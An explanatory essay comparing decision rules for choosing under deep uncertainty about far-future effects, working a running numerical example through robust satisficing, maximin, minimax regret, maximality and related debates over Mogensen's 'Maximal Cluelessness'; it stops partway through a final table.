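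The gain from averaging comes from errors in opposite directions. If a river's flow turns out to be 13 million acre-feet and two forecasts were 12 million and 15 million, their errors are 1 million and 2 million, but their average is off by half a million. If the forecasts were 14 million and 15 million, the average is off by 1.5 million, which is the mean of the two errors. Averaging still protects against picking the worse forecast, but it can't remove an error that all the forecasters share.

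### The sign of far effects

An action's sign has two main possible answers, good and bad, and Dethier expects agreement among models to help most on questions of this kind. In the running table, action C is better than doing nothing on all four models. If the models were independent and each was right about the sign 60 per cent of the time, their agreement would raise the odds that C is better from even to about 5 to 1. If they all rested on one assumption, their agreement would raise the odds only to 1.5 to 1.

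Models of the far future are probably closer to the second case. Suppose four researchers study the long-run effects of bed nets, through economic growth, war, technology and the risk of extinction. Their models look different, but all four may take the link between child mortality and later population from the same demographic study. The researchers may have read the same essays and hold the same view about whether adding happy people makes the world better. They may even have taken up the subject because they already thought nets do good. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that researchers like these would have produced nine favourable models whatever the truth, and that the models are otherwise independent. Nine favourable results then give odds of only about 1.1 to 1.

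Schupbach's account suggests that researchers can partly address this problem by finding an assumption that all the models share and building a model without it, preferably with someone who expects the opposite answer. If the new model gives the same answer, the shared assumption was not responsible for it. This test is more informative than adding another model from the same group, but the assumptions that all the models still share may be false.

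The lack of outcomes is harder to remedy. Forecasters estimate accuracy and correlation from past errors, but nobody has a record of which verdicts about effects a thousand years away were correct. The 60 per cent accuracy in the examples is therefore an assumption. At 50 per cent, agreement among the nine independent models would be no evidence either way, and at 45 per cent it would be evidence of about 6 to 1 against the action. There is no particular reason to think that such models are worse than chance, but they have not had the testing that reassures Dethier about climate models.

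Agreement can also be useful without independence. Analysts use the thousands of runs in a Robust Decision Making study, which all come from one simulation, to cover a range of possibilities rather than as independent evidence. As in Orzack and Sober's special case, if one of the futures is accurate and the plan works in all of them, the plan works. Someone who relies on C for this reason needs grounds for thinking that at least one of the four models has C's sign right, but doesn't need to know how accurate each model is or how the four are related.

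## Rules that use shares, worst cases or regret

A donor who has settled on a set of models still has to use the results to choose an option. In the running example, doing nothing is easy to rule out because C does better on all four models. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes a consensus among decision theorists that nobody should pick an option when another does at least as well in every case and better in some. Choosing among A, B and C is harder, since each is best on at least one model.

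The table below repeats their values and adds each action's regret in brackets.

| Action | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 (0) | 12 (0) | 0 (5) | −36 (37) |
| B | 15 (33) | 8 (4) | 5 (0) | −6 (7) |
| C | 2 (46) | 1 (11) | 1 (4) | 1 (0) |
| Doing nothing | 0 (48) | 0 (12) | 0 (5) | 0 (1) |

In the formulas that follow, v(a, m) is the value of action a on model m.

### Counting models

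Starr's domain criterion favours the action that is best on the largest share of models. Each action's score is

D(a) = the share of models m on which v(a, m) ≥ v(b, m) for every available action b.

A is best on M1 and M2, B on M3 and C on M4, so A wins with two models out of four.

Martin Starr himself counted probability assignments, not models. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, he thought that giving every possibility the same weight made the result too sensitive to one particular set of probabilities. He proposed considering every way of dividing the probability among the possibilities, weighting these divisions equally, and finding the share of them on which each action has the highest expected value. In the running example, A comes first on about 51 per cent of the divisions, B on 38 per cent and C on 11 per cent.

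A wins under both versions, but the two can disagree. If A's loss on M4 were 36,000 instead of 36, A would still be best on two of the four models. But its share of the probability assignments would fall from 51 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, because even a small probability of M4 would then make A a bad bet.

Robust satisficing counts the models on which an action is good enough. If t is the lowest acceptable value, the score is

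S(a) = the share of models m on which v(a, m) ≥ t.

This rule also has a version that counts probability assignments. The next table shows both, with the share of all probability assignments in brackets.

| Bar for "good enough" | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 2 of 4 (68%) | 3 of 4 (93%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | C |
| At least 5 | 2 of 4 (53%) | 3 of 4 (59%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | B |
| At least 10 | 2 of 4 (38%) | 1 of 4 (9%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | A |

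Any of the three actions can win, depending on the bar. Mogensen and Thorstad looked for guidance on setting it in the literature on Robust Decision Making and found none, so presumably decision-makers have to set it themselves. That's reasonable for a water utility, which knows how much water its city needs, but a donor thinking about the far future has no such requirement to meet. The donor could set the bar at zero, so that an action passes if it does more good than harm, but this only compares the action with the baseline. If the donor's alternative were a grant worth 4 units on every model, beating it would mean scoring above 4, and B would win instead of C.

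The rule also doesn't account for how badly an action fails. With a bar of 7, A and B each pass on two models and tie, even though A loses 36 on M4 and B loses only 6. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that robust satisficing could be necessary but not sufficient for a good choice, which would let people settle ties on other grounds. For instance, with a bar of "at least 0", C and doing nothing both pass on all four models, and the donor can then reject doing nothing because C does better on every model.

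### Models as voters

Mogensen and Thorstad use a comparison with elections to argue for counting the models on which an action is good enough, rather than those on which it is best. They treat each admissible probability assignment as a voter and each action as a candidate. The domain criterion then works like plurality voting, in which each voter picks one favourite and the candidate with the most votes wins. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

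A well-known fault of plurality voting is that an option can lose when it is split into similar versions. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, voters choose between a carbon tax and a hybrid policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and the hybrid wins by 60 per cent to 40. If the ballot instead lists two hybrids, one with a more generous subsidy, and the hybrid's supporters divide equally between them, the tax wins with 40 per cent against 30 and 30, although no voter likes it more than before. Under approval voting, most people who accept one hybrid would presumably accept the other, so both would stay ahead of the tax.

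The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the donor finds that A comes in two versions, one slightly better on M1 and the other slightly better on M2. Each version is now best on only one model, so A's lead over B and C becomes a four-way tie. With a bar of 10, robust satisficing would still rank both versions of A ahead of B and C. People can divide any policy into as many variants as they like by changing a date or a budget, and under a good rule, a policy's ranking shouldn't depend on how finely someone has described it.

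Approval voting has this advantage only if voters are willing to approve of more than their favourite (otherwise it becomes plurality voting again) and the bar for approval is a fixed value. But planners who use Robust Decision Making usually define "good enough" as small regret, and adding or removing an option can change the regret of the others. Robert Lempert and his co-authors defended regret by arguing that decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad think that protection against vote-splitting is much more important. They add that a fixed bar makes better sense of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, we would call it a catastrophe even if we learned that nothing could have prevented it, in which case the regret would be zero.

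This is a good argument for preferring robust satisficing to the domain criterion, but there are many other voting rules. Under a Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, who get points according to their position. Suppose the four models are the voters and A, B and C are the candidates. With two points for first place and one for second, B wins with 5 points to A's 4 and C's 3, without anyone having to set a threshold for what counts as satisfactory. Mogensen and Thorstad regard such alternatives as the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing.

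Supporters of approval voting also claim that it is more likely than plurality voting to elect a candidate who would beat every other candidate one to one. In this example that candidate is A, which beats B by 51 per cent to 49 and C by 65 to 35 if every probability assignment has a vote. But with the bar at zero, robust satisficing elects C, which would also lose to B by 89 to 11.

Both counting rules also need a way to measure a share of the assignments, and critics suspect that this measure is really a probability distribution. Analysts who assign no likelihoods to their scenarios face a similar problem. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* points out that they still make implicit assumptions about the range and independence of the uncertain factors.

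### Worst-case rules

The maximin rule avoids counting altogether. It ranks each action by its worst result,

W(a) = the minimum of v(a, m) over all models m,

and favours the action for which this is highest. The worst results are −36 for A, −6 for B, 1 for C and 0 for doing nothing, so C wins. The donor doesn't have to supply probabilities or a bar, and listing M4 twice would change nothing.

Maximin's caution is expensive, though. By choosing C over B, the donor improves the result by 7 if M4 is right, and gives up 13 if M1 is right, 7 if M2 is and 4 if M3 is. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show how much risk aversion the rule implies. They consider someone who maximises expected utility with the function

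u(z) = 1 − e^(−kz),

where z is the payoff and a larger k means a stronger dislike of risk. With equal weights on the four models, A has the highest expected utility at k = 0.001, B at k = 0.01 and C at k = 0.2. As k grows without limit, the worst outcome outweighs everything else, however small its probability, and the ranking becomes the same as maximin's.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in the early 1950s. It mixes the best and worst results, using a weight α between 0 and 1 to express the decision-maker's optimism:

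H(a) = α × (the best value of a) + (1 − α) × (the worst value of a).

The scores are 84α − 36 for A, 21α − 6 for B and 1 + α for C. C scores highest when α is below 0.35, B when it is between 0.35 and about 0.48, and A when it is higher. The software package rapid.robustness, which calculates such measures, sets α to 0.5 by default, and A would be chosen at that value. A donor who doesn't know which model is right will probably find it no easier to say how optimistic to be.

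Maximin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed in the 1980s, makes use of partial knowledge about probabilities. Let P be the admissible set of probability assignments. Each action's score is its lowest expected value on any of them:

G(a) = the minimum, over all p in P, of the sum of p(m) × v(a, m) over all models.

If P contains a single assignment, the rule is ordinary expected value. If P contains every possible assignment, the rule is the same as maximin, because for each action some assignment puts all the probability on its worst model. P can also lie between these two cases. Anderson and Zachary describe planners who start with a few core scenarios and then add extreme ones. The planners know the extreme scenarios are less likely, but not by how much. Suppose the donor similarly knows only that M4 is no more likely than any of the other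 three models. The lowest expected value is then 0 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C. This one judgment is therefore enough to change the choice from C, which maximin picks, to B.

Mogensen and Thorstad object that maximin expected utility and the expected-value version of Hurwicz's rule both give too much influence to extreme probability assignments. They imagine two tax policies that do about equally well if markets work as textbooks describe and about equally badly if markets fail severely. The first policy does much better in moderate conditions, so it seems more robust. Yet these rules rate the two almost equally, and would rank the second higher if it were even slightly better at the extremes.

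In the running example, suppose someone redesigns B so that it yields 14 on M2 and M3 but loses one more unit on M4. Its values are now 15, 14, 14 and −7, and its equal-weight average rises from 5.5 to 9. Maximin still ranks the new version below the old one, because −7 is worse than −6. So does the Hurwicz rule, unless α is 1.

This objection is strongest when the admissible set is wide. In a narrow set, even the most pessimistic assignment is fairly moderate. For example, if the donor knows that M4 is no more likely than the other models, the redesign raises the lowest expected value of B from 5 to 9, and maximin expected utility favours the change. But a donor who is clueless about the far future has a wide set, so the objection applies in the cases that prompted the search for robust rules.

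### Minimax regret

Another odd feature of maximin is that one scenario can decide the choice, even if the plans hardly differ in that scenario and differ greatly in others. For example, a planner deciding how much electricity-generating capacity Britain should build might consider a scenario in which homes switch to hydrogen for heating. Anderson and Zachary point out that the cost of the hydrogen network could make this the worst scenario for every plan. The planner would then choose whichever plan did best in it.

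Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, removes costs that are the same for every option. It ranks each action by its largest regret,

R(a) = the maximum, over all models m, of [the best value any action achieves on m] − v(a, m),

and favours the action for which this is lowest. The largest regret is 37 for A, 33 for B, 46 for C and 48 for doing nothing, so B wins. Planners sometimes call the rule "least worst regret", and researchers have proposed it for choosing flood defences, managing waste and deciding where to build facilities.

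*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two give the same choice only in special cases. One is when the best available value is the same on every model, because each regret is then a constant minus the action's value. In the running example, the best available value is 48 on M1 but only 1 on M4. A cautious action therefore loses far more on M1 than it can save on M4 compared with doing nothing, and minimax regret counts that loss.

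B ranks first only when the donor combines regret with attention to the worst case. Average regret is 10.5 for A, 11 for B and 15.25 for C, so a donor who minimises average regret chooses A. Ranking by average regret always gives the same order as ranking by the equal-weight average of the values, because subtracting each model's best value changes every action's total by the same amount.

Anderson and Zachary also tested the two rules on random problems. Each problem had three options and two equally likely scenarios, with costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The options that maximin selected had an average cost of 0.343, compared with 0.329 for minimax regret. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost would have given 0.325, so minimax regret came close to the best possible result. But the comparison assumes that both scenarios are equally likely, and people use these rules when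 they aren't prepared to assume that.

Both rules still depend on arbitrary choices. Anderson and Zachary prove that if the costs have a suitable shape and a planner can vary n quantities continuously, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the solution. A planner choosing only a level of generating capacity may therefore examine fifty scenarios and end up with a choice determined by two of them. Anderson and Zachary conclude that such rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. The choice of scenarios also matters in the running example, where leaving out M4 switches minimax regret from B to A and maximin from C to B.

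A third rule in this family divides each action's result by the best action's result, instead of subtracting one from the other, and favours the action whose worst ratio is highest. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) applies it to pricing, along with maximin and minimax regret. Ratios make sense for a shop's revenue but are less useful when actions can do harm. On M4, A's ratio is −36 only because the best action there happens to yield 1.

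It is more useful to check, as the same paper does, how well a choice made under one rule does when judged by another. If the donor moves from C to B, the largest regret falls from 46 to 33, but the worst result also falls, from 1 to −6. A donor who can't decide between the rules may still be able to decide whether that trade-off is worth making.

### How often the measures disagree

Engineers have compared many of these rules on real planning problems. In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015), Herman and colleagues studied the water supply of North Carolina's Research Triangle. They varied the methods for generating plans, sampling possible futures, measuring robustness and identifying important uncertainties, and these choices led to substantially different plans. According to McPhail and colleagues' summary of the study, the two regret measures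 tended to agree with each other, but choosing between regret and satisficing measures could change the decision. Herman and colleagues recommended a satisficing measure with several requirements, which analysts should work out carefully with the people affected.

McPhail and colleagues made a broader comparison using 72 plans for expanding the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, 19 policies for releasing water from Lake Como in Italy, and 11 plans for flood protection on the Waas, an imaginary river modelled on a stretch of the Rhine delta. They calculated how often each pair of measures ranked two plans in the same order of robustness. The table gives some of their results, as percentages of all pairs of plans. Two measures that ranked the plans in opposite orders would score 0.

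| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret and equal-weight average | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Maximin and equal-weight average | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Maximin and best result only | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |

Agreement was mostly high, even between rules that work very differently. The main exception in the first three rows is maximin in Adelaide. Many of the plans there did not meet demand in any year of the worst scenario, so maximin scored them all the same, while the other measures still gave them different scores. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from ties rather than opposite rankings.

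Measures can agree on how to rank most pairs of plans and still disagree on which plan is best. Seventy-two plans make 2,556 pairs, so measures that agree on 95 per cent of them disagree on about 128, and these could include pairs of top-ranked plans. The comparison also left out the only satisficing measure among the eleven that McPhail and colleagues analysed.

Other studies also have mixed results. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies by both maximum and average regret. The policies that do best on each measure are similar and stringent until 2050, but then differ in when the world starts removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. The paper adds that satisficing measures might change the rankings more. McPhail and colleagues mention a 2007 study by Lempert and Myles Collins in which expected utility maximisation,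 the precautionary principle and a regret-based measure of robustness all gave similar results.

In *How robust is a robust policy?*, Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt compared five robustness measures on a plan to make Europe's energy system more sustainable. They recommend using several measures, and found it especially helpful to report a policy's average performance separately from its spread. In the running example, a donor who moves from A to B lowers the average result by half a unit but raises the worst result by 30 units. Many people would accept this exchange at once, but a single score doesn't show it.

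The set of scenarios can matter as much as the robustness measure. *Solving the robustness puzzle* (Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues, 2025) compared six measures on Lake Como and a proposed dam in northern Australia. It also compared searching for robust plans from the start with testing plans for robustness only afterwards. The choice between these approaches could make a large difference when the scenarios covered a wide range, depending on the measure. The paper also cites an earlier finding that adding scenarios changes plans' robustness scores considerably but leaves their ranking fairly stable.

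The choice of rule is likely to matter more for actions with unknown long-run effects than it did on the Waas, because an action that might do great good or great harm ranks above doing nothing in some models and below it in others.

### When every action has a catastrophic model

Rules differ most when the set includes models on which an action ends in disaster. Some disasters will happen whatever anyone does. Suppose the donor adds a model of one, M5, on which A yields −999, B and doing nothing yield −1,000, and C yields −1,001. Maximin now favours A, the riskiest of the three actions on the original models, because A makes the disaster one unit less bad than doing nothing would. Minimax regret still favours B, since the regrets on M5 are at most 2. The ranking under robust satisficing doesn't change either, because every action fails on M5.

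Regret is less helpful when the disasters are avoidable. Suppose that, instead of M5, the donor adds four models, and each is catastrophic for just one option:

| Option | Value on its own catastrophic model | Value on the other three added models |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1,000 | 0 |
| B | −1,010 | 0 |
| C | −990 | 0 |
| Doing nothing | −1,005 | 0 |

The largest regrets are now 1,000, 1,010, 990 and 1,005, because on each of these models the donor could have avoided the disaster by choosing another option. Maximin and minimax regret both favour C, and M1 to M4 no longer affect the choice. Both rules would switch to A if a researcher revised C's catastrophe from −990 to −1,001, a change of about 1 per cent, and nobody can estimate the value of a disaster in the far future that precisely.

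Robust satisficing avoids this. With any of the three bars used earlier, it ranks the actions as it did before, because each action fails on all four added models. However, it counts a loss of 1,000 as no worse than a loss of 1. Lowering the bar to −100, so that only catastrophes fall below it, doesn't help, because every option then passes on seven of the eight models.

If the donor can put an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe, maximin expected utility can take the catastrophe's size into account without letting size alone decide the choice. Suppose each of the four catastrophic models has a probability of at most 1 per cent, and M1 to M4 share the rest equally. The lowest expected value is then about −4.2 for A, −4.8 for B, −8.7 for C and −10 for doing nothing, so A is best. If the bound for A's catastrophe is 2 per cent instead, A's lowest expected value falls to −14.3 and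 B is best. The choice therefore depends on whether the donor sets the bound for a very unlikely event at 1 or 2 per cent.

Engineers can often defend a limit of this kind with records of past floods and droughts, though Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that including a few extreme scenarios can lead to costly or risky decisions. A donor considering bed nets has no comparable records. The donor can easily imagine a chain of events in which the nets lead to a larger population and eventually to human extinction, and can just as easily imagine one in which withholding the nets leads to extinction. If the donor admits both possibilities and sets no limit on their probability, maximin compares only how bad the two extinctions would be. The child whom a net would save affects the choice only by slightly changing how bad one of them would be.

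## Rules that require every probability assignment to agree

Maximality lets people choose any action as long as no alternative is better, and it counts one action as better than another only if it has higher expected value on every admissible probability assignment. Unlike most of the rules in the previous section, it doesn't need anything besides the payoffs, such as a threshold, a degree of optimism or a decision to look only at the worst case.

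We can apply the rule to the running example by treating M1 to M4 as the admissible assignments. C beats doing nothing on all four, and no other pair of options has a unanimous winner. Maximality therefore rules out doing nothing and permits A, B and C.

According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), Robert Aumann considered this rule as early as 1962, and Peter Walley later championed it. The rule becomes more selective as the admissible set shrinks, which *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) counts in its favour. If the donor could exclude M4, B would beat C on every remaining assignment, and the rule would no longer permit C.

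A donor who follows maximality is not indifferent between A and B. If the donor were indifferent, a bonus of 1 unit on every assignment would make B the better choice. But B with the bonus is worth 16, 9, 6 and −5, which is still less than A on M1 and M2 and more on M3 and M4, so the donor still has no preference. Mogensen sees this as an attraction of the rule, because it yields no preference where the admissible assignments conflict.

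The philosopher Isaac Levi recommended a stricter rule, which decision theorists call E-admissibility and Mogensen calls the liberal rule. It permits an action only if some admissible assignment gives it the highest expected value of all the options. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that the action must have at least as high an expected value as every rival on the same assignment, whereas maximality allows a different assignment for each rival. A is best on M1 and M2, B on M3 and C on M4, so here the liberal rule also permits all three.

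Mogensen's case for maximality over the liberal rule relies partly on a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense if fewer than a third of the balls are black, and the second if more than a third are, so no single probability assignment favours both. Mogensen thinks a rational person may have these preferences and that the liberal rule forbids them. This isn't a strong argument, because each bet is a choice between two options, and Mogensen notes that the two rules agree when there are only two. The rules can differ only if the gambler treats both bets as a single plan.

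### Bed nets and Batkid

Mogensen's 2021 paper in the *Philosophical Quarterly* applies maximality to the priorities of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. One of their best-known claims is that donors should give to a charity like the Against Malaria Foundation instead of one like the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. In 2013, for example, Make-A-Wish arranged for a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia to spend a day in San Francisco as a superhero called Batkid. The average wish costs about $7,500, more than GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a young child's life with malaria nets. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that the money should go where it saves lives, because saving a life is better than making a wish come true.

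Mogensen replies that this holds only if everything else is equal, including effects on the far future. The nets' uncertain effect on population could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which cutting that risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth many times as much as a billion lives. So almost all of the difference in expected value between the two charities comes from effects that nobody can estimate well. Mogensen thinks a reasonable person's admissible set will include at least one probability assignment on which Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value. If so, maximality permits donating to either charity.

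The bed-net example from the first section shows that even a small disagreement among probability assignments can rule out a preference. The nets were worth 60p − 29, where p is the credence that their far effect is good. If a wish is worth 0.1 on every assignment, the nets are better whenever p is above 0.485. A donor whose admissible set runs from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore has no preference between the two. To prefer the nets, the donor would have to exclude every p from 0.3 to 0.485.

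Mogensen expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities. He also doubts that maximality would require anyone to support work on extinction risks, because there is so little evidence that such work achieves its aim. He admits he can't prove that the admissible set must be this wide. Philosophers have no accepted theory of how wide a set of probabilities a body of evidence supports, so he appeals to intuition. He doesn't insist that maximality is correct, but argues that every rival he knows of has comparable faults. He says he is inclined to believe the usual effective altruist rankings but doesn't know how to defend them.

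Adding more options could change the verdict on Make-A-Wish. Suppose the nets look bad on some assignment because they increase the population and a larger population does harm. On that assignment, a family planning charity would presumably do better than Make-A-Wish. If there is always some charity that targets the problem that makes the nets look bad, Make-A-Wish isn't the best option on any assignment, and the liberal rule forbids it. Maximality would still permit it unless a single charity beat it on every assignment. Mogensen isn't sure that suitable charities exist, since sensible-looking programmes often fail or backfire.

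### Criticisms of the paper

Pablo Stafforini shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* (2019), and readers disputed nearly every step. A commenter called Halstead argued that credences should always be precise, and that otherwise the argument would also apply to our own lives. Smoking might make someone look cool and help them find a better partner, but it is still irrational to smoke. Max Daniel replied that we know much more about our own futures, because they are short, we find out how they are going, and we can often correct mistakes. Someone can quit a job that turns out badly, but can't undo the rescue of a drowning child who grows up to be a dictator. This seems right, and maximality can accommodate it, because a reasonable person's admissible assignments will all favour, for example, staying out of traffic.

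Halstead also thought that Mogensen gave up on the evidence too quickly. Mogensen lists several kinds of study on child mortality and population and says that their differing strengths make firm conclusions difficult, but economists now put little trust in some kinds, such as simple comparisons between countries. Better evidence would narrow the admissible set for the link between child mortality and population, but the link between population and extinction would remain as uncertain as before.

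A third commenter, MichaelA, denied that there is a sharp line between ordinary uncertainty and cluelessness, arguing that even the choice between helping an old woman across the road on Monday or on Tuesday isn't perfectly balanced. People use social media more on Tuesdays, so a kind act might be more widely shared and inspire more kindness, which might lead to more donations and a larger population. MichaelA would treat the admissible assignments as models and take a weighted average of them. Mogensen could agree that cluelessness is a matter of degree, since an admissible set can have any width. But a donor who finds it arbitrary to pick one value of p may find picking the weights just as arbitrary.

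Stafforini objected that a donor who can't find a good long-term project today can still save the money until better evidence arrives. Someone replied that savings give more power to whoever spends them later, and that person may make a bigger mistake. Under maximality, this reply succeeds if even one admissible probability assignment gives saving a lower expected value than spending now.

By contrast, Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, argues that Mogensen's paper understates our uncertainty by leaving out, for example, what alien civilisations might do with the space that humans don't settle. He adds that Mogensen doesn't show why maximality is better than trusting one's intuitions, or justify his own belief in the usual rankings.

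The most common complaint about maximality is that it permits too much. A comment in *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* says that "basically everything becomes permissible" once the rule makes a real difference. In the running example, maximality excludes only one of the four options, the one that was already easiest to reject.

### A coin toss that beats D

Anthony DiGiovanni has used maximality to argue that impartial altruists have no reason to favour any action over any other, because too many relevant possibilities have never occurred to them. The EA Forum invited replies during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), and the judges awarded first place among 76 essays to Elliott Thornley (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). Thornley argues that even people who require every probability assignment to agree are justified in preferring some actions to others.

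A fourth action, D, shows how the argument works:

| Option | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 20 | 5 | 0 | −20 |
| A | 48 | 12 | 0 | −36 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 25 | 6.5 | 0.5 | −17.5 |

No single action beats D on every assignment. A does worse than D on M4, and B, C and doing nothing all do worse on M1. Maximality therefore permits D. But the donor could toss a fair coin and do A on heads and C on tails. The expected value of this plan is the average of A's and C's, which is higher than D's on all four assignments. If the donor counts the coin toss as an option, maximality rules out D. The same is true of a biased coin if the chance of A is between 40 and 56 per cent.

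D is vulnerable because it doesn't have the highest expected value on any admissible assignment. Thornley uses a theorem from game theory by which, for any such action, some random mixture of the other actions has a higher expected value on every admissible assignment. (The theorem requires, among other things, that any weighted average of admissible assignments also be admissible.) *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* also notes that maximality and the liberal rule coincide once people can randomise.

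In Thornley's own example, a donor has no idea whether a proposition X is true and must choose between a bet that saves 100 lives if X is true, a bet that saves 100 lives if X is false, and saving one life for certain. Saving one life is better than the first bet if X is very improbable and better than the second if X is very probable, so maximality permits it. But tossing a coin to choose between the two bets saves 50 lives in expectation, however probable X is.

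Thornley uses the coin toss only to show what is wrong with D, not to recommend randomising. If the certain option saved 60 lives, it would beat the coin toss at every probability of X, and it would be the best of the three options when that probability was between 40 and 60 per cent. Thornley advises avoiding actions that are never best and choosing one that is the sole best option on at least one admissible assignment, since no alternative, random or not, can beat such an action on all of them. In the running example, this rules out D and doing nothing and permits A, B and C.

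A donor can follow this advice by picking any admissible assignment and maximising expected value under it, which Thornley describes as almost a return to the starting point. The difference, as a reader pointed out, is that this donor has only avoided choosing badly. The donor can't say that the action is the best one, and may use a different assignment for the next decision. Thornley accepted that "almost" was probably an overstatement.

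### Clifton's doubts

Jesse Clifton, who judged the competition with Mogensen and DiGiovanni, called this a neat argument but said it didn't yet change his mind about cluelessness. His main reason is that being the best option on one assignment is "a very thin form of support", because the same action can be terrible on another. In his example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be an employee's best option on one admissible assignment but terrible on another, where it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. In the running example, A is best on M1 and M2 but loses 36 on M4.

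Clifton is therefore reluctant to let this kind of support override other moral considerations. Suppose D keeps a promise, while A, B and C break it. Thornley's rule forbids D, though the donor has no particular reason to think that any one of the other three would do more good. Thornley answers that the rule describes only what impartial concern for consequences forbids. D might still be permissible once the donor takes other moral views into account.

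It is also hard to tell which actions are never best. Thornley gives the example of donating $5 to Make-A-Wish. To be best on some assignment, this would have to do better than donating either $4.99 or $5.01, and it is hard to see how reflection on existing evidence could support that. Clifton worries that one could say the same about nearly any action. Thornley replies that extreme actions, such as giving away all one's money, are less vulnerable to this problem because nobody can give more, but concedes that even these might face it if giving everything a millisecond earlier or later counts as a different action.

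A reader also found a gap in the test. If a cent makes no difference, the three donations tie for best, so it is false that $5 is never best. The Make-A-Wish example still works if the value of a donation rises or falls steadily with its size, because on every such assignment either a larger or a smaller gift is better than $5. The test is less useful for choices such as a career, which people can't adjust in such small steps.

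Clifton also questions whether anyone has to prefer the coin toss to D. Once the coin has landed, the donor is left with either A or C, and maximality ranks neither above D. A donor who preferred the toss therefore loses that preference whichever way the coin lands. Thornley admits that this is odd but thinks that denying the preference creates a problem too. Maximality was supposed to guarantee one judgment, that higher expected value on every admissible assignment is enough to justify preferring an option, and the donor would have to say that this is sometimes false.

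### Degrees instead of unanimity

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, rejects the demand for unanimity itself, objecting that maximality gives every admissible probability assignment a veto. Suppose a group of beings faces a lifetime of torture, and the options are to do nothing or to take an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing. If slight new evidence raised the bottom of that range from adding a nanosecond to preventing one, maximality would require the action, although the case for it had hardly changed. Mogensen and Thorstad had already made a similar complaint about vetoes.

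Vinding proposes that an action can be better than another to a degree. An action that is ahead on every admissible assignment gets the full score of 1. Otherwise the score depends on the range of each action's expected values. If m is the midpoint of an action's range and h is half its width, the degree to which A is better than B is

(m of A − m of B) / (h of A + h of B).

A's values run from −36 to 48, so its midpoint is 6 and its half-width is 42. The scores for the running example are:

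| Comparison | Difference between midpoints | Sum of half-widths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 | 42 + 10.5 = 52.5 | 0.03 |
| A over C | 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 | 42 + 0.5 = 42.5 | 0.11 |
| B over C | 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 | 10.5 + 0.5 = 11 | 0.27 |

A ranks first by a narrow margin. C scores 1 against doing nothing because it is ahead on all four assignments. If C's value on M4 fell from 1 to −0.01, maximality would permit doing nothing, while C's score on Vinding's measure would fall only to 0.99. Vinding suggests betting on the best-scoring options in proportion to their scores.

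The formula is one example of a graded rule, and Vinding doesn't claim that it is the best one. It ranks options in the same order as the Hurwicz rule with optimism set at one half, so it shares the weakness of ignoring everything between the extremes. The redesigned B from the previous section gains 6 on M2 and 9 on M3 and loses only 1 on M4, but Vinding's formula ranks it below the original because its midpoint falls from 4.5 to 4. Vinding recognises that the formula is too simple in this respect and suggests giving more influence to better-supported assignments. But a donor who could say which assignments had better support would already be less clueless.

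Another, older objection to midpoints comes from the philosopher Adam Elga. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, he considered a rule that treats a credence between 10 and 80 per cent as exactly 45 per cent. He thought this defeated the purpose of using a range, since people adopt ranges on the grounds that the evidence doesn't support an exact number. Vinding replies that the midpoint at least minimises the largest possible error, and that maximality's jump from no preference to full preference is even more arbitrary.

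Mogensen, as a judge, found Vinding's objections to maximality important but wasn't sure what a graded preference is. Maximality is a rule for deciding whether one action is preferable to another, which seems to be a yes-or-no question.

### Backgrounds and blurred endpoints

Clifton objects that adding the same background to both actions can reverse Vinding's verdict. Vinding supplied an example in the comments, with four admissible assignments, P1 to P4, and a background Z that neither action affects:

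| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A′ | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
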